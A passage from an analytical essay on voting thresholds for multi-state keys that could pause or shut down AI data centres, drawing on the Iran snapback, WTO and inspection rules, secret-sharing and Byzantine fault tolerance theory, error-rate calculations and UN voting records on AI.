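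The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes furthest in requiring votes to block a decision rather than to adopt it. When a panel rules on a trade dispute, its report stands unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. Before 1995, a report took effect only if every member accepted it, so the loser could block it. The loser can still appeal, which now stalls the case because nobody sits on the appeals body.

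### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Under the Security Council's ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. The Council therefore adopted an unusual procedure, known as snapback, which Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*.

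Any state in the deal could notify the council that it believed another participant had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody proposed one within ten days, the council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed, the old sanctions returned at the end of the thirty days. A single veto, which could normally block sanctions, could therefore restore them, as could a shortage of votes.

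France, Germany and the UK triggered the procedure in August 2025, two months before it was due to expire. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

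A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative said, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void". The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions back in force since 27 September 2025.

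One objection, in a 2025 United Nations document, is that the process has to start with the nuclear deal's own dispute procedure. The three European countries had invoked that procedure in January 2020, but Sievers and Daws record that its time limit was then extended without a new deadline. Russia also accused the three of breaking the deal themselves. Britain answered that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. Russia has since argued that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and left the council with no basis for discussing the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

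The permanent members still disagreed in June 2026 about whether the sanctions applied, according to the UN's *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. France, Britain and the United States held that they did, and Russia and China held that they didn't.

The snapback reversed the veto only for the sanctions themselves. A panel of experts was supposed to monitor them, but appointing it required consensus, which the council never reached. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The committee that oversees the sanctions has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so it needed no renewal, but Russia and China also opposed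 reactivating it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

An AI enforcement system could fail in the same way. If four keys can pause a data centre but sending inspectors takes a unanimous vote, a state that could not block the pause can still prevent anyone from checking that the machines are off. The chips would at least settle whether the pause had taken effect, because they would stop when enough valid signatures arrived. But they could not check whether the signatories had first consulted the other members or had good grounds for alarm, so disputes over those questions would continue after the machines had stopped.

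| Procedure | What starts the action | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection | One state's request | 31 of 41 council members voting against |
| Nuclear test inspection | One state's request and 30 of 51 votes | 22 council members not voting in favour |
| WTO panel report | A ruling by the panel | Every member voting against, or an appeal |
| Iran snapback | One participant's notification | Nine of 15 votes to continue relief, with no veto |

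The snapback was easy to trigger but hard to reverse. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them takes an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. Under escalating thresholds, by contrast, supporters would need more votes the longer they wanted a measure to last. The three European countries also had a reason to trigger snapback before October 2025, when they would have lost the power to do so. Britain said it had offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

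### Four, eight and eleven keys

In this invented example, fifteen states hold one key each, and a set of data centres runs by default. Any four states can order a 72-hour pause, any eight a 30-day pause, and any eleven a longer shutdown. Both pauses end automatically.

| Action | Keys needed | Keys that block | Blocs of five needed | Blocs of five that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour pause | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
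| 30-day pause | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Longer shutdown | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If the states form three blocs of five, one worried bloc can stop the machines on Monday and has until Thursday to persuade a second. Those two then have thirty days to persuade the third. If they fail, the machines restart, so one bloc can still block a lasting shutdown, but not the first month of it. A month may be long enough to test a suspicious model and produce evidence that persuades the third bloc. Such evidence will not help if that bloc already accepts the danger and is holding out for money.

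Blocs also make false alarms more common. If each bloc judges as one and has a 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, at least one bloc will do so 27% of the time. With fifteen independent states, each with the same 10% chance, at least four will do so only 5.6% of the time. Blocs also slightly reduce the chance of catching the hard-to-see danger, from 70% to 66%, when each bloc recognises it 30% of the time.

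The longer shutdown needs a restart rule. If it has no end date and restarting takes eleven keys, any bloc can keep the machines off for as long as it likes, and the others may be afraid to agree to a shutdown at all. If it expires every six months unless eleven key-holders renew it, any bloc can end it by refusing to renew it. If it has no end date and restarting takes eight keys, two blocs have to agree to restart, so no single bloc controls the decision. But two blocs could then switch on a system that the third still believes is dangerous.

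Changing the thresholds must require at least eleven keys. If eight were enough, two blocs could lower the threshold for a long shutdown to eight and then order one.

### Repeated pauses

Without a limit on repeated pauses, the higher thresholds would be useless. Any bloc could use the four-key rule to order a new 72-hour pause whenever the last one ended, and about 122 pauses would keep the data centres off for a year. Two blocs could do the same with twelve or thirteen 30-day pauses.

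The chips could limit this by accepting each key for only one 72-hour pause in any thirty days. A bloc of five would use four keys on its first pause and have only one left, so it could stop the machines for at most three days in thirty. All three blocs acting separately could stop them for nine days. A similar limit on 30-day pauses, perhaps one every six months, would keep two blocs from repeating those pauses to create a permanent shutdown. The disadvantage is that a bloc that had used its pause could not respond alone to a second danger that month, and a rival might wait until then to start a risky training run.

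Another option is to require more keys for a second pause than for the first. A united bloc of five could still meet a threshold of five on its own, so the threshold would have to rise from four to six before the bloc needed outside support.

The other key-holders could also have the power to cancel a pause, much as the chemical weapons council can stop an inspection. If cancelling took ten keys, the other two blocs could do it together within hours. This would quickly end a malicious pause, but it would also end a justified one when only one bloc had recognised the danger, which is the situation the low threshold is meant for. The chemical weapons council may stop an inspection only on limited grounds, but a chip that counts signatures cannot check the key-holders' reasons for signing.

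Penalties for abuse would not interfere with the pause itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews each challenge inspection afterwards and can consider making a state that abused its right to request one pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty goes further by letting its council temporarily suspend an abusive state's rights to request inspections and to serve on the council.

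For an AI enforcement system, the equivalent penalties would be to bill the offending bloc for the idle data centres or to have the chips reject its keys for a period. Someone would have to decide that a pause was abusive, and with three blocs there is no neutral judge. If the decision required eleven keys, the accused bloc could veto its own punishment. If it required eight, the other two could suspend the third's right to order pauses just before starting something it would have wanted to stop. A bill is less dangerous than a suspension because a bloc that has been billed can still order another pause.

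## Can any rule prevent both seizure and blockade?

When three equal blocs hold the keys, requiring any two of them to agree prevents both seizure and blockade by a single bloc. No rule can prevent both if two blocs hold all the keys, however it weights or combines the votes. The short proofs of these results also show which thresholds work for blocs of other sizes.

### The workable thresholds

Suppose the largest bloc holds b of the n keys. To prevent seizure, m has to be greater than b. To prevent blockade, the n − b keys outside the bloc have to be enough to act, so m can be at most n − b. A workable threshold therefore satisfies

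b + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − b.

A threshold can prevent both seizure and blockade only if the largest bloc holds less than half the keys, or n ≥ 2b + 1, where b is the number of keys that bloc holds. If there are fifteen keys and the largest bloc has five, any threshold from 6 to 10 works. If it has seven, only 8 works. If it has eight, no threshold works, because m would have to be at least 9 to prevent seizure and at most 7 to prevent blockade.

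The number of thresholds that prevent both seizure and blockade is n − 2b, where n is the number of key-holders and b is the size of the largest bloc. Each existing member that joins the largest bloc reduces this number by two, and each new key-holder that stays outside it adds one. If two blocs of five merged in a system of 15 key-holders, six new key-holders would have to join from outside the merged bloc before any threshold worked.

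A system with only one workable threshold is fragile. Suppose there are two blocs of seven and one unaligned state. With m = 8, neither bloc can act or block alone, but the unaligned state decides every question on which the blocs disagree, so each bloc needs to bribe or threaten only one government.

### Two blocs that include everyone

Cryptographers have a more general condition that depends on which parties might act together, not only on how many. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer proved it in 1997 for a different problem, in which parties who distrust each other want to compute something from their private data without revealing it. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer restate the result in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*. The parties can always do this if no two of the groups that might secretly pool their information contain all the parties between them. Otherwise, some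 computations are impossible.

A rule for enforcement keys can prevent both seizure and blockade if and only if no two blocs together include every key-holder. Suppose blocs A and B do include every key-holder. If A cannot block an action, the key-holders outside A must be able to take it by themselves. They all belong to B, so B can take the action alone, which is a seizure.

If no two possible blocs together include every state, a suitable rule always exists. The designers can let an action proceed once all the states outside at least one bloc have signed. No bloc can then block an action, because the other states can go ahead without it. No bloc can seize the system either, because it would have to contain every state outside another bloc, and the two would then include every state, contradicting the assumption. Cramer, Damgård and Maurer (2000), in *General Secure Multi-party Computation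 from any Linear Secret-Sharing Scheme*, use the same two requirements in a theorem, namely that no group of potential cheaters can unlock the secret, but everyone outside the group together can.

The impossibility proof assumes nothing about how the rule counts votes, only that an extra signature never invalidates an order. Weighted votes and double majorities therefore cannot get around it. If two united blocs hold all the keys, every rule that allows any action amounts to one of these four:

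| Who must sign | Who can seize | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either bloc | A and B | Nobody |
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| Both blocs | Nobody | A and B |

Suppose bloc A has eight states with 40% of the computing power, and bloc B has seven states with 60%. A majority vote gives A control if each state has one vote, and gives B control if votes are proportional to computing power. Requiring a majority of both states and computing power gives each bloc a veto. Designers can choose a different row for each action by setting separate thresholds for pausing, restarting and changing the rules, but every action still falls into one of the four rows.

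The condition covers alliances that might form as well as existing ones. Suppose five states always side with Washington, five always side with Beijing, and the other five could all join either camp. Each possible bloc then has ten members, and the two together include all fifteen states, so no rule can prevent both seizure and blockade. The two-of-three rule works for three blocs only while they stay separate.

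### When only one side is united

Weighting votes can help if the states outside the largest bloc do not form a bloc of their own. Suppose eight of fifteen states form a bloc and the other seven act independently. With one vote each, no threshold works. If each bloc member has one vote and each other state has two, there are 22 votes. At a threshold of 12, the bloc cannot order a shutdown alone with its eight votes, and the other seven states can order one without it with their 14. The bloc needs two outside states either to order a shutdown or to block one.

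Intelsat's cap of 40% on any governor's votes had a similar effect. This approach would be harder to apply in an AI enforcement system, because eight governments would have to accept half-weight votes on the grounds that they are allies, which they might deny. The weights would also be wrong as soon as the alliances changed.

In theory, a rule can withstand much larger groups if its designers know exactly who might be in them. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) gives an example with fourteen parties, eleven of which may cheat together. Seven of the fourteen correspond to the points of the Fano plane, a figure with seven points and seven lines in which each line has three points and any two lines share one. The cheaters can be everyone except the three parties on one line. If any complete line can authorise an action, the three honest parties can always act, and the eleven cheaters can never act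 alone because every line includes at least one of the honest three.

This arrangement shows that the size of a bloc matters only because designers rarely know which states will be in it. It would be absurd as a treaty, because three states could shut down the machines of the other eleven, and a single unexpected alliance would make it fail.

### Consent from each side

Designers who must give up one of the two protections can choose which. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out key-sharing schemes that prevent seizure but allow blockade. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons 1990) gives the example of a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. The Americans cannot act without two Russians, however many Americans agree. Simmons calls such a scheme compartmented.

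If each team has three members, an ordinary 4-of-6 threshold would allow fifteen combinations of four people. Six of these consist of one whole team plus a single defector from the other. The compartmented rule excludes those six and leaves nine, because it requires two members from each team. One traitor or absentee therefore can neither give nor withhold a country's consent. Simmons's scheme thus prevents both seizure and blockade by a single team member, but it gives each country a veto.

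This is sensible when doing nothing is safe, as with restarting machines after a shutdown or decrypting a dangerous model's weights, but not for ordering running machines to shut down.

A neutral agency with its own key could break the deadlock. If two blocs and the agency each hold one key and any two are enough, neither bloc can act or block alone. The agency could instead hold a piece that the blocs need before their own keys work. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes a missile battery whose twelve officers hold shares that are useless, even all together, until their commander sends one more piece. After that, any two officers can launch. An agency in the commander's position could stop the blocs from misusing a low threshold, but it could also block them by itself. The 2-of-3 scheme avoids that, but it depends on the agency's staff being loyal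 to neither bloc.

### When key-holders sign two conflicting orders

This section has so far considered only whether an order takes effect. A dishonest key-holder might also sign two contradictory orders, such as a new chip rule and a secret extension of the old one. Aarne and Petrie worry about this trick. Computer scientists call participants Byzantine if they may misbehave in any way, including this one.

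To prevent conflicting orders, any two groups large enough to issue an order must share at least one honest member, who would refuse to sign both. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) combines this with a requirement that there be enough honest members to act without the others. *Secret Quorums* (2024) explains that cryptocurrencies use the same principle to stop people from spending the same money twice.

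Any two groups of m key-holders out of n share at least 2m − n members. If up to b key-holders are dishonest, the shared members are certain to include an honest one only if 2m − n is at least b + 1. Preventing blockade still requires m to be at most n − b. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3b + 1. With fifteen keys and four dishonest key-holders, m has to be 10 or 11.

| Keys in the largest bloc, of 15 | Thresholds that prevent seizure and blockade | Thresholds that also prevent conflicting orders |
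|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 5 to 11 | 10 or 11 |
| 5 | 6 to 10 | None |
| 7 | 8 | None |
| 8 | None | None |

Three blocs of five therefore fail this stricter test. Suppose m = 10 and C is dishonest. A and C sign a stricter limit on training. B, which has not seen the new limit, signs an extension of the old one, and C secretly signs that too. Both orders have ten valid signatures, so C can run some of its chips under the old limit while A's run under the new one. Raising m to 11 prevents this but lets any single bloc veto an order. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) describes the same problem with three computers, one of which sends each of the other two a vote for a different proposal.

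The two orders can have different thresholds, as long as these add up to at least n + b + 1, where n is the number of approvers and b is the size of the largest bloc. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a new rule needs all n signatures, so an extension needs only b + 1. With fifteen approvers and a largest bloc of five, any extension threshold from 6 to 10 prevents both the secret extension and a forced lockdown. The drawback is that any single approver can veto a new rule.

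The stricter test is unnecessary for an order that nobody can contradict, such as a shutdown with a fixed end date and no early restart. It is also unnecessary if key-holders cannot sign two conflicting orders. In that case, according to *uBFT* (2022), 2b + 1 participants are enough, as long as anyone who checks a signature can pass the proof on to others. Aarne and Petrie's idea of a protected processor that numbers everything it signs could be used to stop key-holders from signing conflicting orders.

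But the system then depends heavily on each state's signing processor. With fifteen keys and m = 8, two groups of eight signers may have only one member in common. If that state has broken into its own processor, it could sign one order with seven of the others and a conflicting order with the remaining seven. A public record of all orders would reveal the conflict to governments, but not to chips in an isolated data centre whose owner controls what they receive.

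A rule designed around known rivalries can sometimes pass the stricter test when no threshold does. Cramer and colleagues consider two camps of twenty states each, whose members mostly trust their own side. They assume that up to eighteen states in one camp might conspire, but at most three if the conspiracy includes both camps. An ordinary threshold would need 55 key-holders to tolerate eighteen conspirators, and they report that no weighted threshold works either.

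One rule that works accepts an order signed by all twenty states in one camp and at least two in the other, or by any 37 of the 40. Any two such orders have an honest signer in common, and the honest states can always issue an order. This relies on each camp having at least two members who refuse to join a conspiracy. If either whole camp might conspire, the impossibility proof applies again, because the two camps together include every state.

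### Honest mistakes

A rule that no bloc can abuse may still produce wrong decisions. Suppose again that each decision-maker errs 10% of the time in either direction.

| Who decides | Votes needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown if there is no danger | Chance of a missed shutdown if there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 independent states | 8 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Three blocs of five | One bloc | 27.1% | 0.1% |
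| Three blocs of five | Two blocs | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three blocs of five | All three blocs | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three blocs makes each error about 800 times as likely as with fifteen independent states. That rule is still better than leaving the decision to one bloc, which would be wrong 10% of the time. The other two rules nearly eliminate one error but make the other happen in more than a quarter of cases.

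Much depends on how each bloc decides. The table's figures are for blocs that judge as one, perhaps because the smaller members follow the largest. If the five members instead judge independently and then all vote with their majority, the bloc errs only 0.9% of the time, and two of the three blocs err together only 0.02% of the time. That error rate is still higher than for one vote among all fifteen members, in line with the earlier research on voting in subgroups that *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) cites. But it is less than a hundredth of the rate for three blocs that each follow a leader.

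Errors with a common cause are worse because no threshold can remove them. If there is a 1% chance that the same faulty test misleads all fifteen states, the chance of a wrong decision is at least 1%, about 300 times the chance calculated for independent states.

Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, uses the same 10% error rate for members of councils that can override the software of networks built on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. He counts hacked keys, lost keys and refusals as failures. With a 6-of-8 threshold, member failures could force a wrong result 0.002% of the time and prevent a necessary override 3.8% of the time. Buterin warns that members are not fully independent, because they could collude, or someone could hack or coerce several of them in the same way.

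At least three of the eight members of the councils Buterin describes must come from outside the network's main organisation. The organisation can therefore hold at most five seats, one short of the six needed to act, but any three members can block action. To deal with slow responses, Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two. This is much like setting a low threshold for a short pause, and it is acceptable because a delayed withdrawal does little harm.

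### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Equal error rates are desirable only if the two errors are equally harmful and equally likely. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived the best threshold for cases where they are not. He intended the formula for relay circuits, safety monitors and committees.

If states judge independently and each is right 90% of the time, a state is nine times as likely to vote for a shutdown when the danger is real as when it isn't. Each vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds of real danger by nine, and each vote against divides them by nine. After m votes in favour and n − m against, the odds have changed by a factor of 9^(2m − n), so only the margin matters, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes. If the danger was a toss-up beforehand, an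 8–7 result makes it 90% likely, the same as a single state's vote in favour would. A result that close should also raise doubts about the 90% figure, because fifteen such states would split 8–7 in only about one decision in 3,000.

The group should order a shutdown when that factor is at least

β = (chance of no danger × cost of a wrongful shutdown) ÷ (chance of danger × cost of a missed shutdown).

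Solving for the number of votes gives

m = n/2 + ln β ÷ (2 ln 9), rounded up.

If β is 1, the best threshold for fifteen states is a simple majority of eight votes. It rises to nine once β exceeds 9, and each further vote requires β to increase by another factor of 81.

If the danger is real in one case out of a hundred, the best threshold depends on how much worse a missed shutdown is than a wrongful one, and on who is voting.

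| Cost of a missed shutdown relative to a wrongful one | 15 independent states, 10% errors | 15 independent states, 40% errors | Three blocs, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 states | 14 states | All three |
| 100 times | 8 states | 8 states | Two |
| 10,000 times | 7 states | 2 states | One |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 states | None | None |

"None" means that keeping the machines off gives the lowest expected loss, whatever the vote. Even a unanimous finding of no danger would leave too much risk, so the group should not have let the machines run in the first place.

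When states judge accurately and independently, the best threshold hardly depends on how much worse a missed shutdown is than a wrongful one. A government that considers them equally bad and one that considers a missed shutdown a million times worse should want thresholds only three votes apart. With three blocs, the first government should require unanimity and the second should require no vote at all. Blocs therefore make it much more important to agree on how bad each error is, which is probably what their members disagree about most.

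The two error rates can also differ. If each state notices a hard-to-see danger only 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, Sah's general formula gives a threshold of three out of fifteen when β is 1. The threshold is low because a state's failure to raise the alarm is weak evidence that all is well. But with blocs of five, one bloc could meet that threshold alone, so any action requiring so few keys would still need a time limit.

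States may also differ in how accurately they judge. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, show that the best rule weights each member's vote by how informative its judgement is. By their formula, a state that is right 90% of the time should have over five times the weight of one right 60% of the time. Accuracy is a separate reason for unequal votes from computing power or population, and it could favour a small country with excellent inspectors.

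Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich assume, however, that everyone on the committee wants the same outcome and agrees on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A bloc that orders a shutdown to cripple a rival wants a different outcome and has not misjudged the evidence, so giving it more votes for having good scientists would make matters worse. It therefore makes sense to rule out thresholds that allow seizure or blockade before using the formula to choose among the rest, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

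Nobody knows most of the numbers the formula needs. No state has a record of judging whether an advanced AI system was about to cause a catastrophe, so any error rate assigned to a state is a guess. Nobody knows how often such dangers will arise, and estimates of the harm range from an industrial accident to human extinction. Analysts can estimate only one input from a long record, how often states act together, and that record comes from votes on other subjects.

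## How independent key-holders are in practice

Fifteen keys may represent fifteen independent decisions or only three, depending on how often their holders act together. The longest record of how often states act together comes from the UN General Assembly, where they have voted on each other's proposals since 1946, including some about AI since 2024.

### Votes on AI

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, and China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

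That agreement lasted less than two years. In February 2026 the United States called a new scientific panel on AI an overreach of the UN's mandate and demanded a recorded vote on appointing its 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States lost by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour of the appointments.

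Nine months later, Russia introduced a text on AI governance in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, and this time the European Union objected along with the United States. The text passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

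The two questions were similar. The Russian text covered support for the scientific panel that the Europeans had voted to appoint in February, and it called for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The EU complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Who proposes an action, and by what route, can therefore matter as much as what the action does. If Russia asked for an emergency shutdown, some states might refuse to sign an order that they would have signed if Germany had asked.

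Regional and political groups were also less united than their joint statements suggested. In February, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large group of developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Paraguay voted against the panel and Tunisia abstained, though both belong to that group. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, but after the vote it joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

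A third vote on AI divided states differently. In October 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records 115 votes for, 8 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina and Burundi, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

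None of NATO's 32 members supported it either, with three voting against and 29 abstaining. The EU split by NATO membership, since its four members outside the alliance (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) all voted in favour. The EU might therefore count as one key-holder on AI governance and as two on AI in weapons.

Absences can also keep key-holders from reaching a threshold. The vote on the panel was 117 to 2, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. If every member had held one key, 117 signatures would have met a simple-majority threshold of 97 but not a two-thirds threshold of 129. The Russian text's 79 votes would have met neither. Some absences are involuntary, since a state that falls two years behind on its UN contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. States sharing keys would have to decide whether a member that stopped paying kept its key.

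### Fifteen keys and five resolutions

Real votes can show how a smaller council might have behaved. Suppose fifteen states each hold one key: the five permanent members of the Security Council, plus Brazil, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A yes vote in the First Committee counts as a signature. A no or an abstention counts as a refusal, because either way the chip receives no signature.

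| Subject of the 2025 resolution | UN vote (for, against, abstaining) | Keys in favour, of 15 | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 115, 8, 44 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Faster nuclear disarmament | 127, 39, 12 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Nuclear proliferation in the Middle East | 145, 6, 29 | 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Meeting on help for victims of nuclear weapons | 167, 4, 5 | 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Experts on verifying nuclear disarmament | 167, 2, 2 | 13 | 1 to 13 |

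All five resolutions passed easily at the UN. The council would have acted on all of them with a threshold of five, on three with a threshold of eight, and on only one with a threshold of eleven. If each permanent member had a veto, the council would have acted on none, because the United States withheld its support every time.

The two resolutions with nine keys in favour had different sets of supporters. China and Russia supported the resolution on the Middle East, while Germany and the Netherlands abstained. Germany and the Netherlands supported the resolution on help for victims, while China abstained and Russia voted against it. Japan and South Korea supported both.

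Over the five resolutions, the fifteen states produced only seven patterns of signing and refusing. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates would have signed all five orders. Britain, France and India would have signed only the order on verification. Germany matched the Netherlands, and Japan matched South Korea. China, Russia and the United States each had a pattern of their own.

Seven is a rough figure, and another choice of states or resolutions would change it. It also counts states that merely agree as if they were allies, because a list of votes doesn't show the reasons behind them. India, France and Britain, for example, are not a bloc on nuclear weapons, and their reasons for refusing were probably different. States that happen to agree today can separate when the question changes, whereas members of a real bloc sign together even when some of them have doubts.

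Votes on separate paragraphs can hint at whether a state is following its bloc or its own view. Belgium and Canada voted for one operative paragraph of the resolution on AI in nuclear command, while most of NATO abstained or voted against it. Both then abstained with the others on the text as a whole. That could be alliance discipline, but both had also abstained on another paragraph, so they may have disliked part of the text.

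### Estimating where states stand

Political scientists have tried to make better use of states' full voting records. The simplest method is to count how often two states vote the same way, but the count also changes when the agenda does. Suppose two states disagree on every resolution about the Middle East and on half of all others. If 20 of 100 votes concern the Middle East, they agree 40% of the time. If 40 do, they agree only 30% of the time, although neither state's positions have changed.

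*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses UN votes to place each state on a line in each year, and gives each resolution two cut-off points on that line. A state on one side of both points will probably vote yes, one between them will probably abstain, and one on the other side will probably vote no. Many resolutions return every year in nearly the same words, so the model keeps their cut-off points fixed. If a state changes its vote on a repeated text, that counts as evidence that the state has moved.

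A state's position on the resulting line mostly measures how much it supports the US-led international order. States close together on the line are poor candidates to hold independent enforcement keys, at least on questions that divide the world in the usual way.

In the model, opposition to a resolution comes from one end of the line, so a vote in which both ends object and the middle approves can be explained only as chance. The United States and Russia, for example, cast the only two votes against the resolution on verification experts, while China, Britain and France voted in favour. This pattern seems especially likely for limits on what the strongest states may build, including limits on AI. A designer who counted on the American and Russian key-holders to check each other could therefore find both refusing the same order.

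Positions also change quickly. The United States led a resolution on AI in March 2024 but opposed the AI panel in February 2026, after a change of president. In the same month it abstained on a resolution supporting Ukraine, which passed by 107 votes to 12, according to Business Magazine's *US abstains from voting on anti-Russian resolution on Ukraine* (2026). A threshold chosen in early 2024 on the assumption that the United States would vote with Europe would have been out of date within two years.

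These votes are weak evidence of how states would act in an emergency. Assembly resolutions on such subjects bind nobody, and diplomats usually have weeks to consult their capitals. A government that knows a text will pass can vote for it to please someone or against it to make a point. Roll calls also leave out much of what states agree on. According to the United Nations, the First Committee adopted 14 of its 63 texts in 2025 without a vote.

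Even states that agree a danger is real may not decide quickly. A declaration on preparing for pandemics was supposed to pass by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other states objected. allAfrica (2026) reports that the Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3. A seventeen-day delay does little harm to a non-binding declaration, but it could make an order to shut down a dangerous AI system useless.

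### Votes with consequences

The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer comparison, because its decisions can lead to sanctions. It has 35 members and decides most questions by a majority of those voting yes or no.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors by nineteen votes to three, with eleven abstentions and two members not voting. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, although it had been preparing for much longer. In November the Board voted nineteen to three, with twelve abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. Iran responded by ending an inspection agreement it had made in September.

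Russia and China voted against both resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in June and Niger in November. The two African states had military governments with close ties to Moscow.

The June resolution won 86% of the votes that counted under the Board's rule. In a 35-key system, however, its nineteen yes votes would be nineteen signatures, only one more than a simple majority and five short of two-thirds. Most of the other sixteen states abstained, perhaps because they accepted the inspectors' evidence but did not want to take sides.

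Support had been much wider in June 2022, when thirty members backed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate and only Russia and China opposed it. Both the membership and the question had changed by 2025, so the fall to nineteen does not measure how many governments changed their minds. But the later resolutions had more serious consequences, and states may become more reluctant to sign as the consequences grow. If so, votes on harmless declarations will overstate how many keys would be available for a real shutdown.

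### Why a threshold creates blocs

Besides the blocs that already exist, states can form new ones because of the voting rule. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2003) explains why in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Members of a group can agree to vote among themselves first and then all vote with their majority. This makes each member more likely to decide the final result, but usually makes everyone else less likely to do so.

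The table below applies his argument to fifteen states that each independently favour an action half the time. A state is decisive if changing its vote would change the outcome. Blocs have five members, and each bloc follows its internal majority.

| Number of blocs | Threshold 8: bloc member decisive | Threshold 8: other state decisive | Threshold 11: bloc member decisive | Threshold 11: other state decisive |
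|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.0% | – | 6.1% |
| One | 33.4% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Two | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.2% | 1.6% |
| Three | 18.8% | – | 9.4% | – |

With a threshold of eight, the first five states to form a bloc gain a great deal, and the other ten lose two-thirds of their influence. Five of those ten can recover most of it by forming a second bloc. Everyone then has slightly less influence than at the start, but if only one bloc dissolved, its members' influence would fall to 7%. Gelman therefore calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

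The threshold changes these incentives. With a threshold of eleven, independent states are so rarely decisive that the first bloc gives even the states outside it more influence, because five votes moving together make a total near the threshold more likely. A second bloc then leaves the remaining five states with almost no power, which gives them a strong reason to form a third. Raising the threshold to guard against existing blocs could therefore encourage new ones.

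In Gelman's model, the best size for a bloc is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, which for fifteen states is between five and six. The model assumes that voters act independently, are equally likely to vote either way, and care only about being decisive. Real states also care about the outcome, and a government that often disagreed with its bloc would gain little from more influence. Gelman finds that when voters' preferences differ, coalitions form only if their members are fairly evenly balanced. A bloc of habitual opponents is therefore unlikely, but states with similar interests might well form one.

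### Pressure on small key-holders

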